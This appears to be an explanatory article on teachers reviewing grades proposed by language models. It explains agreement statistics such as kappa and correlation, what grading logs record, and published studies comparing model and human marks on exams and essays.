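# Teacher review of grades proposed by language models: agreement rates, overrides and what they measure

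## How a teacher reviews a grade proposed by a language model

In teacher review of machine-proposed grades, a large language model (a program that generates text in response to written instructions) proposes a score for a student's work, and a teacher accepts or changes that score before it counts. Teachers and examiners have used this method for essays, short answers, mathematical proofs and recorded clinical examinations. Its main attraction is that it saves time. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, gives the example of an instructor with fifty economics essays of 1,500 words each. Reading each essay once and writing 200 words of feedback on it means reading and writing a total of 85,000 words for one assignment. A model can draft scores and comments for all fifty essays in minutes, and the instructor then checks them.

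### One answer, from question to final grade

Suppose a science teacher asks her class why a puddle dries up on a warm day even though the water never boils. Her three-point rubric gives one point each for naming evaporation, for saying that particles leave the surface of the water, and for saying that some particles have enough energy to escape below the boiling point. A student writes, "The sun warms it so some of the particles get enough energy to fly off the top into the air. It doesn't need to boil."

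The grading software joins the question, the rubric and the answer into a prompt, which is the text the model receives. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reproduces a prompt from a course on economics and computing. It instructs the model to pick exactly one rubric item in each category, add up the items' points, and treat the sample solution as a guide that the student's answer need not match. The model must reply with the student's identifier and a grade, in a fixed format that software can read. Two copies of o3-mini, an OpenAI model, graded each submission, and a third copy chose which of the two grades to output.

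Suppose the model returns 2 points for the puddle answer, with a short explanation that the student describes particles escaping and mentions their energy but never names evaporation. That 2 is the provisional score, or M.

A more generous prompt might well have produced a 3. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) ran six model configurations on a seven-question university exam, using the same rubric with a strict prompt and then with a lenient one that credited valid ideas despite imperfect wording or notation. Under the lenient prompt, all six came closer to the human graders' scores; for ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking, the average gap fell from 2.29 points per question to 1.87. The exam had only about 28 scripts. The researchers also wrote the lenient prompt after seeing that the strict one produced marks that were too low, so the direction of the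 change is not very surprising. But the results show that the proposed grade, M, depends partly on an instruction about leniency that the reviewing teacher may not have written and may never see.

What the teacher sees varies with the software. In Canvas, a learning platform that Instructure sells to schools and universities, she opens the student's work and clicks Auto-Evaluate. According to Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader*, ratings and comments then appear against each criterion of the rubric, she may change any of them, and she finishes by clicking Submit Assessment. Instructure made the feature generally available in April 2026. The ratings are already in the form, so she can keep them just by submitting the grade, but changing them takes extra work. A Reset button clears the evaluation and starts a new one. If a teacher resets twice and keeps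 the third result, it is unclear which of the three numbers should count as M, and any tally of her changes will depend on which one is used.

Shakur, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS*, describe a more elaborate system, which UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas has used since 2023 on more than 7,000 student performances, mostly from clinical skills exams. Their example is a rubric item that asks whether a written document has a clear structure, with descriptions for scores of 0, 1 and 2. The item is stored as a spreadsheet row, which the software turns into part of a prompt, typically alongside 8 to 20 other items. The model answers in free prose, and a further step sorts the answer into evidence from the document, a rationale and a score. The score stays "pending" in a queue until an evaluator accepts it or overrides it with a comment. Evaluators can also accept scores in bulk,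 which the developers intend for items where the model's score clearly matches the rubric.

The final grade, F, is the score after the teacher's decision. If the science teacher keeps the 2, that is an acceptance, and F is 2. If she decides that "fly off the top into the air" is a child's description of evaporation and enters a 3, that is an override, and F is 3.

### The unaided score

Nothing in this sequence captures the score the teacher would have given on her own, the unaided score, or H. By the time she decides, she has seen the 2 and the reason for it, and a displayed score can pull on the judgement of the person who sees it. The database has a field for M and a field for F. It usually has none for H, and no later analysis can work H out from the other two with any certainty. Here are four ways the puddle answer could go:

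| What the teacher does | M | H | F | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the answer, thinks 2 is fair, accepts | 2 | 2 | 2 | Accepted |
| Would have given 3 alone, but the explanation about the missing word persuades her | 2 | 3 | 2 | Accepted |
| Accepts the whole class's scores at once without opening the answer | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 | Accepted |
| Reads the answer, disagrees, enters 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Overridden |

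The three acceptances are recorded identically. The override is more informative because the teacher has moved away from the proposed grade, but we can still only guess at H, the grade she would have given without seeing the proposal. On an essay worth twenty points, she might raise a 12 to a 14 when she would have given 16 on her own.

To judge whether any of these grades is right, a researcher needs a reference score, which is the score a study treats as correct. Three experienced markers who have seen neither M nor F might grade the puddle answer and agree on 3. In that case M was a point too low, and every acceptance in the table left the error in place, including the one by the teacher who read carefully and thought 2 was fair. Some reference scores are less well supported than this. Sapkota and Murshed used the scores of the exam's human graders as the reference, so any mistake by those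 graders is counted as an error by the model.

A school that wants H needs someone to grade without seeing M, which is called blind grading and uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save. Some software preserves a rough version of H by having the teacher judge the answer before the model drafts anything. On Tutoria, a feedback platform that works with Moodle and Google Classroom, the teacher tags a short answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the model drafts its feedback from that tag. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) analyses 1,349 of these drafts and what 117 teachers did with them. The study covers comments and has no numerical scores, and a three-level tag is a coarse judgement.

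Other tools use the model even earlier in the process. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a pilot in grades 8 to 12 in which teachers could let students see the model's feedback and resubmit before the teacher returned a grade. The teacher may therefore be reading work that the student has already revised to suit the model. Even a teacher who graded it without seeing the model's grade would be grading the revised answer rather than the original.

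### What the log holds

Software can easily record whether the teacher accepted the provisional score, what new score she entered, how she edited the comment, and how long the answer stayed on her screen, but not whether she read the answer. If she changed the score, it can record only the reason she chose to write down, if any, which may not be why she changed it.

Time on screen partly closes the first of these gaps by showing when a teacher accepted a grade too quickly to have read the essay. At 250 words a minute, one of Copeland's 1,500-word essays takes six minutes to read, so a teacher who accepts the grade after forty seconds has not read the whole essay in that sitting. Ten minutes on screen is much weaker evidence of whether the teacher read it, because they may have read it twice or left the desk. Timing hardly helps with an answer as short as the one about the puddle, which takes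 only a few seconds to read carefully.

Actual logs differ a good deal in which of these items they keep:

- OASIS keeps the rubric version, the prompts, the model's name, its raw replies and each item's review history. An override comes with a comment on the disagreement. Time on screen is absent from the list of records that Shakur and colleagues give.
- The feedback tool in *AICoFe* (2026) displays, for every message sent to a student, how much of the text came from each of three language models and how far the teacher altered it.
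- The log data in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* cover assignments, submissions, resubmissions and whether the teacher returned feedback through the platform. Those counts cannot yield an override rate, the share of reviewed provisional scores that teachers change.

*AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) reports on 19 secondary teachers whose classes made 936 submissions, with a median "AI grading coverage" of 92.2% per classroom. Coverage means that somebody pressed the grading button, which students could also do if their teacher allowed it. This log figure therefore doesn't measure whether teachers reviewed the results or what they did with them.

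The status labels in OASIS need similar care. An item is marked "accepted" whether an evaluator weighed the evidence and agreed or accepted it in bulk with many others. Shakur and colleagues estimate that bulk acceptance and targeted overrides reduce manual grading effort by 95 to 97%, which would leave about two to three minutes of review for every hour of earlier marking. This is the developers' own estimate from daily operation, without a controlled comparison. The time saved may be reasonable if the model's scores are good, but the log alone cannot show whether they are.

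### From essay-scoring programs to general models

Computers scored essays long before language models. Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, published early results from his Project Essay Grade in 1966, and in 1999 the Educational Testing Service began using e-rater on essays from the GMAT, the business-school admission test. A human reader and the program scored each essay separately, and another human reader scored the essay if the two scores were more than a point apart. The first reader did not see e-rater's score, so the procedure produced an H for every essay. Programs of that generation were also narrow. Sapkota and Murshed describe older short-answer graders that relied on shared vocabulary, measures of similar meaning or classifiers made for one task. These could do well when the range of right answers was small, but often failed on valid explanations that nobody had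 anticipated or when they were used in another course. A general language model can be used with any rubric. The science teacher can write her puddle question in the afternoon and have thirty provisional scores by evening, without any marked answers to train the model on. Unlike at the testing company, though, usually nobody has compared the model's scores with human ones on that question, and the only human reader is a teacher who has already seen M.

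### How many teachers grade with AI

Grading is still one of the less common uses of AI in schools. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) covered a representative sample of 545 American teachers, from preschool to twelfth grade, in April and May 2026. Of these, 62% had used AI for their work, and 15% of those users, or about 9% of all teachers, had used it for grading or written feedback. The share who let a model propose scores is probably lower, since the 9% includes teachers who only had it draft comments.

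British figures are close. In a June 2026 YouGov survey of 1,033 UK teachers, 8% of those who used AI said they marked or graded with it, as Kenney reports in *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) reports a higher figure from a year earlier, with 16% of American public-school teachers saying they used AI tools to grade at least once a month. Gallup had a larger sample, 2,232 teachers, and asked how often they used AI for each of nine tasks, whereas Ipsos gave AI users a list to tick. The wording may account for much of the gap. Together, the Gallup and Ipsos surveys seem to suggest that between one in eleven and one in six American teachers grade with AI. Neither survey covered universities or exam boards.

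Teachers who grade with AI have mostly had to work out for themselves how to review its grades. K-12 Dive reports that nearly 60% of teachers in a later Gallup survey had received no guidance on using AI to grade or give feedback. In the Ipsos survey, only 23% said their school had a formal policy on teachers' use of AI. Ipsos did not ask how teachers check a score before they pass it on.

### Two claims about review

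People who recommend that teachers review a model's grades generally argue that review catches errors. In Peetz Stephens (2026), *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing*, panellists at a webinar on assessment say that humans should stay in the process to check that the model's scores fit the rubric and to look for mistakes. One panellist, Victor Lee of Stanford University, adds that a teacher's own comments and scoring help to avoid the model's biases. Shakur and colleagues treat no score as final until an evaluator has reviewed it, and legal duties of human oversight rest on much the same expectation.

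The other claim, usually implied rather than stated, is that a low override rate shows a good model. This depends on the claim about errors. If teachers changed 3 provisional scores out of 100, the other 97 are evidence that the model was right only to the extent that the teachers would have noticed and changed wrong scores. Testing either claim requires an unaided score or a reference score for the same answers, and an ordinary grading log contains neither.

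## How agreement between teacher and model is calculated

Suppose the science teacher with the puddle question grades ten answers herself before she looks at the model's scores. For each answer she then has an unaided score, H, and a provisional score, M, both out of 3:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (H) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
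| Model (M) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| M − H | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The model gave the same grade as the teacher on seven answers, one point more on two, and two points less on one. Researchers can summarize a table like this as a single number in several ways. In the formulas below, n is the number of answers, Σ means the sum over all answers, and a bar marks an average.

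| Measure | Formula | Ten puddle answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | answers with M = H, divided by n | 70% |
| Adjacent agreement | answers with M and H at most one point apart, divided by n | 90% |
| Mean signed difference | Σ(M − H) / n | 0 |
| Correlation (Pearson's r) | Σ(M − M̄)(H − H̄) / √(Σ(M − M̄)² × Σ(H − H̄)²) | 0.70 |
| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | 0.57 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ | 0.70 |

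Exact agreement is the easiest measure to understand, but it counts a score three points off the same as a score one point off. Adjacent agreement treats every one-point difference as a match, whether the scale has three points or thirty. Some publications use "adjacent" only for scores exactly one point apart and list exact matches separately, so it helps to check which definition each figure uses before comparing them.

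The mean signed difference shows which grader gives higher scores on average. A positive value means that the model does. For the puddle answers it is zero, because the two extra points cancel the two missing ones. The mean absolute difference, which ignores the signs, is 0.4 points. It shows how far apart the two scores are on average, regardless of which is higher.

Correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line in a plot of M against H, regardless of where the line sits. If a teacher gave three essays 8, 10 and 12 and the model gave them 11, 13 and 15, the correlation would be 1, even though the model scored every essay three marks too high. The correlation would also be 1 if the model compressed the teacher's scores evenly into half the range.

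Cohen's kappa compares exact agreement, pₒ, with pₑ, the agreement expected by chance if each grader kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. The teacher and the model each gave one 0, two 1s, three 2s and four 3s, so pₑ is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.30. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 0.57. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa counts all disagreements equally, however far apart the two scores are.

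In quadratic weighted kappa, Dₒ is the average of (M − H)² over the real answers, and Dₑ is the same average over every possible pairing of one of the model's scores with one of the teacher's. Squaring makes a two-point miss count four times as much as a one-point miss, so answer 10 accounts for two-thirds of the disagreement in the table. Dₒ is 0.6 and Dₑ is 2.0, so kappa is 1 − 0.6/2.0 = 0.70. Textbooks usually write the formula with weights of (i − j)² / (k − 1)², for scores i and j on a scale with k possible scores, but the (k − 1)² cancels out. Squaring also removes the direction of each miss, so kappa doesn't show whether the model scored an answer higher or lower than the teacher did.

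None of these measures shows which grader was right, since the teacher's own grade may be wrong. The formulas also work on any two columns of numbers, including M and F from a grading log. In that case, exact agreement is only the share of provisional scores that teachers accepted, and it is unclear what an acceptance means.

### Why kappa falls when most students pass

In each of the two classes below, a teacher and a model both mark 100 answers as pass or fail, and they agree on 90 of them.

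| | Evenly split class | Mostly passing class |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 85 |
| Both fail | 45 | 5 |
| Teacher passes, model fails | 5 | 5 |
| Teacher fails, model passes | 5 | 5 |
| Exact agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the evenly split class, each grader passes 50 answers, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for passes plus 0.5 × 0.5 for fails, or 0.50. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the mostly passing class, each grader passes 90 answers, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

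The lower kappa points to a weakness in the model's grading. In the mostly passing class, the model failed only five of the ten answers the teacher failed, compared with 45 of 50 in the evenly split class. A program that passed every answer without reading any would also reach 90% exact agreement in the mostly passing class, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa can fall even when the model is equally accurate. A model that matches the teacher on 90% of her passes and 90% of her fails has a kappa of 0.80 in a class with 50 passes and 50 fails. In a class with 90 passes and 10 fails, its exact agreement is still 90%, but its kappa is 0.59. A kappa from one class or exam therefore does not apply to another with a different spread of scores, and a low value may partly reflect students who all did about equally well. Publishing the full table of counts alongside kappa lets readers check whether it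 does.

### How little "within one point" can mean

Adjacent agreement is the share of answers on which two scores are at most one point apart. On a scale from 1 to 3, a grader who gives every answer a 2 without reading any of them reaches 100%. Longer scales make the measure more demanding, but graders can still agree often by chance. If two graders each pick a score from 0 to 4 at random, there are 25 equally likely pairs. Five are exact matches and eight are one point apart, so the graders land within one point of each other 52% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 2, the figure is 78%.

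Exact and adjacent agreement can differ widely with real graders, too. In a 2024 study by Tamara Tate of the University of California, Irvine, covered by The Hechinger Report, ChatGPT scored within one point of a human on 89% of a batch of 943 essays. It matched the human score exactly only about 40% of the time, while pairs of human raters matched each other exactly about half the time.

In November 2026 CoGrader, a company that sells an AI essay grader to teachers, announced that its tool had scored 98.3% of 1,764 responses from STAAR, the Texas state tests, within one point of the official score (*CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point*, EdTech Chronicle, 2026). These are the vendor's own figures. Exact agreement was 80.4%. Agreement within one point was 99.7% for short answers and 96.0% for essays, which implies that roughly 62% of the responses were short answers.

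Agreement within one point means almost nothing for the short answers, which are scored from 0 to 2, according to CoGrader's product page *AI STAAR SCR Grader*. The tool can miss by more than one point only by giving a 0 to an answer worth 2, or a 2 to an answer worth 0. A program that gave every short answer a 1 would have reached 100%, slightly better than CoGrader. Essays are scored from 0 to 5, so 96.0% within one point is more respectable, though it still leaves about 27 of perhaps 670 essays with a score at least two points away from the official one.

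CoGrader's founder, Gil Flores, defends the measure by saying that one point is the state's own standard for two human raters. That is only partly true. In *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing tests, the Texas Education Agency applies the one-point tolerance only to essays, separately for the ideas score (0 to 3) and the score for conventions such as grammar (0 to 2). On a short answer, any difference between the two raters sends the response to an expert.

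I would not rely on a comparison between CoGrader's exact agreement of 80.4% and the 63 to 75% it gives for pairs of trained human raters, because exact agreement depends heavily on the type of question. In the spring 2024 tests, the Texas Education Agency found that two raters matched on 90 to 97% of short answers worth one point, 68 to 84% of those worth two, and about 60 to 74% of scores for each part of an essay. CoGrader's human range looks like the Texas figures for essays and two-point answers, while its 80.4% is an average over everything in its set. A fair test would compare the tool with human raters question by question.

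The 1,764 test responses came from scoring guides and rater-training materials that the state has released, and the tool uses the released scoring guides as calibration examples. The announcement does not say whether CoGrader kept the test responses out of the calibration set. If it did not, the calibration examples included some of the official scores the tool was supposed to predict.

### A correlation of 0.97 from a generous marker

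Correlation has a different weakness, which a small study of university exams shows. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) tested Claude Code on a handwritten computer graphics midterm at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Claude Code is a tool that Anthropic makes mainly for programming, and it can read files and carry out long tasks without further instructions. The exam was marked out of 20, with answers in Arabic and English. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, graded a sample of 20 papers without seeing the model's marks.

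The correlation between the two sets of totals was 0.97, so the teacher and model ranked the students in almost the same order. But the model gave 12.13 marks on average and the teacher 11.45, a gap of 0.68. With only 20 papers, the true average gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.01 marks.

Even the gap of 0.68 marks is probably too low. After the blind grading, AlGhamdi compared the two sets of marks and re-examined some of the disagreements. He raised eight of his own marks to match the model's, changed three more of his own for other reasons, and corrected seven of the model's. All the main results use these revised grades, so the correlation of 0.97 does not strictly compare his unaided marks with those the model proposed. The gap was 1.13 on the original marks. In a separate sample of 15 papers, where he changed nothing, the model's marks were 1.18 above his, and 1.37 above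 when it graded the same papers again a week later. The two runs correlated at 0.96, so the model was consistently generous.

A difference of about one mark can change a student's grade if the student is near a grade boundary, which the course sets at 10 for a pass, 14 for a B and 17 for an A. If the model adds the average 0.68 marks, a student whom the teacher would give 9.5 gets about 10.2 and passes. If it adds 1.13, the gap from the original marks, a student on 9 also passes.

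Individual papers vary around that average. AlGhamdi calculates "limits of agreement", the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which should include about 95% of papers. The limits run from 0.66 marks below the teacher's score to 2.01 marks above it. His discussion section reverses these directions, but the averages show that the model gave higher marks than the teacher. Within these limits, a paper the teacher scored at 8 could pass when marked by the model, and one the teacher scored at 10.5 could fail. Subtracting 0.68 from each of the model's totals would remove the average gap, but individual papers could still be up to about 1.3 marks out in either direction.

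AlGhamdi had told the model to flag any total within two marks of a boundary. The boundaries were 10, 14 and 17, so the rule taken literally covers every total from 8 to 19, a range that included nearly every student. The model flagged 46 of the 60 papers it graded, mainly because of this rule.

Agreement also looks higher on total scores than on individual questions, because a mark too many on one question can offset a mark too few on another. Teacher and model matched on 99% of multiple-choice marks, but on only 55 to 65% of marks for the other question types. Quadratic weighted kappas for those other types were between 0.65 and 0.74, a range commonly labelled "substantial" agreement.

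Two one-mark questions had the same rate of exact agreement but very different kappas. One asked what a student in an argument about image quality was trying to prove, and the other was part of a problem about monitor refresh rates. On each question, the teacher and the model gave the same mark on 12 of 20 papers, and their marks differed by about a quarter of a mark on average. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.65 on the image question and 0.15 on the monitor question. Kappa was probably lower on the monitor question because the marks were bunched closely together, so chance alone would have produced small differences. The model also made real grading errors, as it tended to give credit for definitions of the technical terms that did not address the question.

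Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute point out in *Skewed Score* that ordinary agreement measures cannot separate random noise from a consistent lean in one direction. They propose a regression in which each score depends on who gave it and on things like the length of the answer. This estimates the grader's lean and gives a range of plausible values for it. They also suggest setting a range of differences that are too small to matter and checking whether all the plausible values fall inside it. Their demonstrations use simulated scores, so they show how the method works, not how any real grader behaves. Still, this is the right kind of estimate for a school with a pass mark to ask for.

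### Thresholds in the testing industry

Testing companies had to decide when a scoring program was good enough long before teachers could ask a language model for a grade. Many of them use criteria from a framework that Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012. The Texas Education Agency applies three of these to its automated scoring engine, along with a fourth from PARCC, a group of American states that developed shared school tests:

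- Quadratic weighted kappa between machine and human should be at least 0.70. Texas uses this for combined essay scores, where it has no matching figure for two humans.
- Elsewhere, the kappa between machine and human should be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two humans.
- The standardized mean difference should be no larger than 0.15 in either direction. This is the machine's average score minus the human average, divided by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.
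- Exact agreement between machine and human should be no more than 5.25 percentage points below that between two humans. This is the PARCC rule, from 2015.

ACT's *CRASE Essay Scoring Model Performance* (2023) also treats the 0.10 rule as the industry standard. ACT, which runs a college admission test, checked its essay-scoring engine on 165 combinations of essay question and scoring dimension. About 92% of these met the rule for kappa, and 85% met ACT's benchmark for exact agreement.

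The criteria can give different results for the same question, which is a good reason to use several. On a two-point question in the tenth-grade Texas test, two human raters gave the same score 84.1% of the time, while the engine matched the final human score on 77.0% of a validation sample. This gap of 7.1 percentage points failed the rule on exact agreement. Kappa was 0.85 between the human raters and 0.79 between the engine and the final human score, and this difference of 0.06 passed the rule on kappa. In the much larger random sample, the question passed both rules.

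AlGhamdi's exam gives a sharper example. One can rewrite quadratic weighted kappa in terms of the correlation r, the standard deviations s of the two sets of scores, and the difference between their averages:

κ = 2 × r × s(M) × s(H) / (s(M)² + s(H)² + (M̄ − H̄)²)

The standard deviations in the Claude Code study were 2.74 for the model and 2.79 for the teacher. With r = 0.97 and the gap of 0.68, the formula gives a kappa of about 0.94, far above 0.70. With the same correlation and standard deviations, the model could have been about 2.4 marks too generous on average before kappa fell to 0.70. The standardized mean difference is much more sensitive to this gap and is already about 0.25, well outside the limit of 0.15. A school that looked only at kappa would therefore approve this grader, even though it fails the full set of criteria.

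Kappa can also be high when many individual scores don't match. On the ideas score for the fourth-grade essay, which Texas reports on a scale from 0 to 6, the engine's kappa with the human score was 0.87. The engine matched the human score exactly on only 49.3% of essays and was off by two or more points on 10.6%, about 3,400 of the 31,955 essays in the sample. Kappa stayed high because the scores were widely spread. The ten puddle answers have a kappa of exactly 0.70, even though one of the ten students lost two of the three points.

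The rule that compares machine with human is easier to pass where humans agree less. On one two-point question for fourth-graders, two human raters reached a kappa of only 0.68. The engine reached 0.74, but 0.58 would have been enough to pass. Poor agreement between humans may mean that the rubric is unclear, and in that case a machine that passes is only about as unreliable as the people it replaces, though it seems reasonable not to demand more of a machine than of a trained rater.

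These thresholds also apply only if the human graded independently, which is why Texas doesn't show its raters the engine's score. If a grading tool shows M to the teacher before she decides, the scores in its log cannot meet this condition, however high the kappa between M and F is.

I think a threshold on kappa is best used to reject bad graders. A model that falls well below 0.70 on a reasonably varied set of answers is probably not worth a teacher's time, but a model above it may still be unsuitable for a particular use. A two-point miss on a practice essay matters little if the student can ask about it the next day, but on a final exam it can decide whether someone passes. An overall kappa does not show whether such misses fall near the pass mark or mostly on one group of students. To check the pass mark, an examiner can count how many students pass on the teacher's score but fail on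 the model's, and how many do the reverse. This needs plenty of students near the mark, and a sample of twenty papers will rarely contain enough.

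## Agreement when teacher and model grade separately

Several studies from 2026 compare a model's scores with those of people who graded the same work without seeing the model's scores. Agreement ranges from close to almost none.

Three of these studies used short or technical answers. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 answers from an exam in which computer engineering students wrote Linux commands. Three instructors graded every answer separately. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a proof question from a course on economics and computing. Sapkota and Murshed used a university exam in discrete mathematics.

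OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* compares three models' marks with the official marks on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) does the same for 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words.

| Study | Work graded | Models | Scale | Two humans | Human and model |
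|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | 1,200 Linux answers | GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro, GLM 5 | Up to 0.25–1.25 points each | Correlation 0.95 | Correlation 0.79–0.89 |
| Mahinpei and colleagues | 30 submissions, five parts each | o3-mini | Rubric levels | Same level 87% | Same level 63–67% |
| Sapkota and Murshed | About 28 scripts, seven questions each | Six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Points per question | Not measured | Exact agreement 22% at best |
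| OpRaise | 761 psychology essays | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, combined | 0–100 | No figure | Same degree class 35–63% |
| Kay and colleagues | 50 bioscience essays | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 Instant | 0–100 | Not measured | Model's mark 24 below to 21 above |

The last column mixes different measures, so it can't be used to rank the studies. Only the Linux and proof studies show how often two people agreed when grading the same answers. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether a model graded badly or the work was hard to grade.

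### Task, rubric and model

A Linux command usually either works or doesn't, and the instructors gave full marks or nothing to about three-quarters of the answers. They had an unusually detailed rubric, built up over several terms, that listed accepted solutions and common mistakes for each question, with a set deduction for each mistake. When the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, had this rubric, its scores correlated at 0.89 with the instructors' combined scores. Its scores were off by an average of 0.10 points per question, while two instructors typically differed by about 0.03. Agreement fell as the questions moved from commands that only display information to commands that manage running programs.

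The rubric raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.06 for all four models. The best and worst models differed by about 0.04 with or without it. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues conclude that the rubric matters more than the choice of provider, which is true of this exam by a small margin. Both of their printed prompts include the correct answer, so the gain probably comes from the rubric's listed deductions and alternative solutions.

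On the mathematics exam, the choice of model mattered much more. With the lenient prompt, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended had an average correlation of 0.56 with the human scores on each question, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had 0.19. With the strict prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash's exam totals were practically uncorrelated with the human totals (0.01). Gemini had trouble with the full file of answers, which the researchers then split into three, so some of its errors may have little to do with mathematics.

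The lenient prompt brought the totals closer to the human ones but did not clearly improve the ranking of students. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended, the average gap in exam totals fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. With 28 scripts, the drop in correlation could easily be chance. Even an 8-point gap is large, since the human totals spanned only about 30 points.

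Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, compared five models with human markers on structured questions, essays and scientific plots. They attribute the differences between formats to how far explicit criteria can determine the mark. This explanation fits the contrast between Linux commands and essays, although the Linux and essay studies also differ in their students, models and rubrics.

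The same models can also agree well with official marks at one university and poorly at another. OpRaise's combined mark fell in the same degree class as the official mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. The average gap was 5.2 marks at both Cambridge and Nottingham, yet quadratic weighted kappa was 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.42 at Nottingham. OpRaise points to differences in assignments, students and the spread of marks, and advises each university to test a system on its own work. Its figures may slightly overstate agreement, because it used a fifth of the essays to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model and then included those essays in the results.

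### One proof question in five parts

Mahinpei and colleagues chose the hardest proof question from a mid-semester assignment. It had five parts, A to E, with later parts depending on earlier ones. For each of the 30 submissions, a graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a system built on o3-mini separately chose a rubric level for the quality of the solution. They agreed on these percentages of submissions:

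| Part | Two assistants | Graduate and model | Undergraduate and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| B | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| C | 73% | 63% | 63% |
| D | 70% | 67% | 47% |
| E | 93% | 33% | 33% |
| All parts | 87% | 67% | 63% |

On part E, the two assistants chose the same level for 28 of the 30 submissions, but the model matched each of them on only 10. The assistants therefore agreed on at least 18 submissions where the model differed from both. On part D, the graduate assistant matched the undergraduate on 21 submissions and the model on 20 (67%), so the model did about as well as another person. That 67% would be hard to interpret without knowing how often two people agree on the same question.

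The assistants and the model also graded how clearly each proof was written. Agreement was higher on this, at 95% between the assistants and about 80% between either assistant and the model, but agreement with the model again dropped to around 60% on part E.

When the two assistants disagreed, often one of them had missed a mistake. The model often found the mistakes but took off more points for them than the assistants did. In the course's rubric for a sample problem, a proof with minor gaps earns 6.5 points out of 8 and one with significant but incomplete progress earns 5, so treating a gap as major rather than minor lowers the grade by 1.5 points. The model also took off points for skipping steps that the course allowed students to omit, and sometimes for taking a different route from the instructor's solution, even though its prompt said that other routes were acceptable. This harsher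 grading probably mattered most in the later parts, where the assistants made allowances for earlier mistakes.

Tests before the main study suggest that agreement also depends on how many submissions contain mistakes. On short-answer problems, the model chose the same rubric level as the human grader for 85% of submissions without mistakes, but only 25% of those with mistakes. The samples were small, but the gap is large. At those rates, agreement would be 79% in a class where nine in ten students answered correctly and 55% in a class where half did. A model can therefore have high agreement in a strong class even when it is unreliable on answers with mistakes, which most need grading.

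In this study, 13 other assistants ranked unsigned feedback on the same submissions, with writing their own from scratch as one of the options. Where both human graders had left comments, the model's feedback came first in 28 of 81 rankings, slightly ahead of the graduate assistant's 25, but it also came last in 23. Where neither had commented, the assistants preferred writing their own feedback to using the model's by 60 rankings to 52. They liked the model's detail when a proof had serious errors and found it excessive when the proof was correct. The rankings covered only comments, and no assistant graded with the model's score on screen, so the study doesn't show whether the model's scores would have improved the assistants' grading.

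### Essay marks bunched in the middle

The widely read Times Higher Education headline *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (August 2026) comes from Kay and colleagues' study of bioscience essays. The human markers gave an average of 66.1 out of 100. The researchers tried two models with four prompting methods each, and six of the eight combinations gave clearly higher averages, by about 2 to 7 marks.

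The averages depended heavily on how the researchers presented the essays. GPT-5.1 Instant averaged 3.6 marks below the human markers when given only the rubric and an essay, but 7.3 marks above them when given the same rubric and all the essays one after another in a single chat. The difference of about 11 marks is wider than most British degree classes. Examples of human marks, with or without the markers' comments, narrowed the gap only modestly.

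The headline describes the averages correctly but not the marks for the best essays. Kay and colleagues estimate that the models would give about 16 marks more than a human to an essay the human marked at 50, and about 13 fewer to one marked at 80. Both essays would therefore get about 66 or 67 from the models. The researchers say that the models still broadly distinguished stronger from weaker work, but by these estimates they barely did. Agreement was worse on individual criteria than on overall marks, with a gap of up to 40 marks for one essay's organization.

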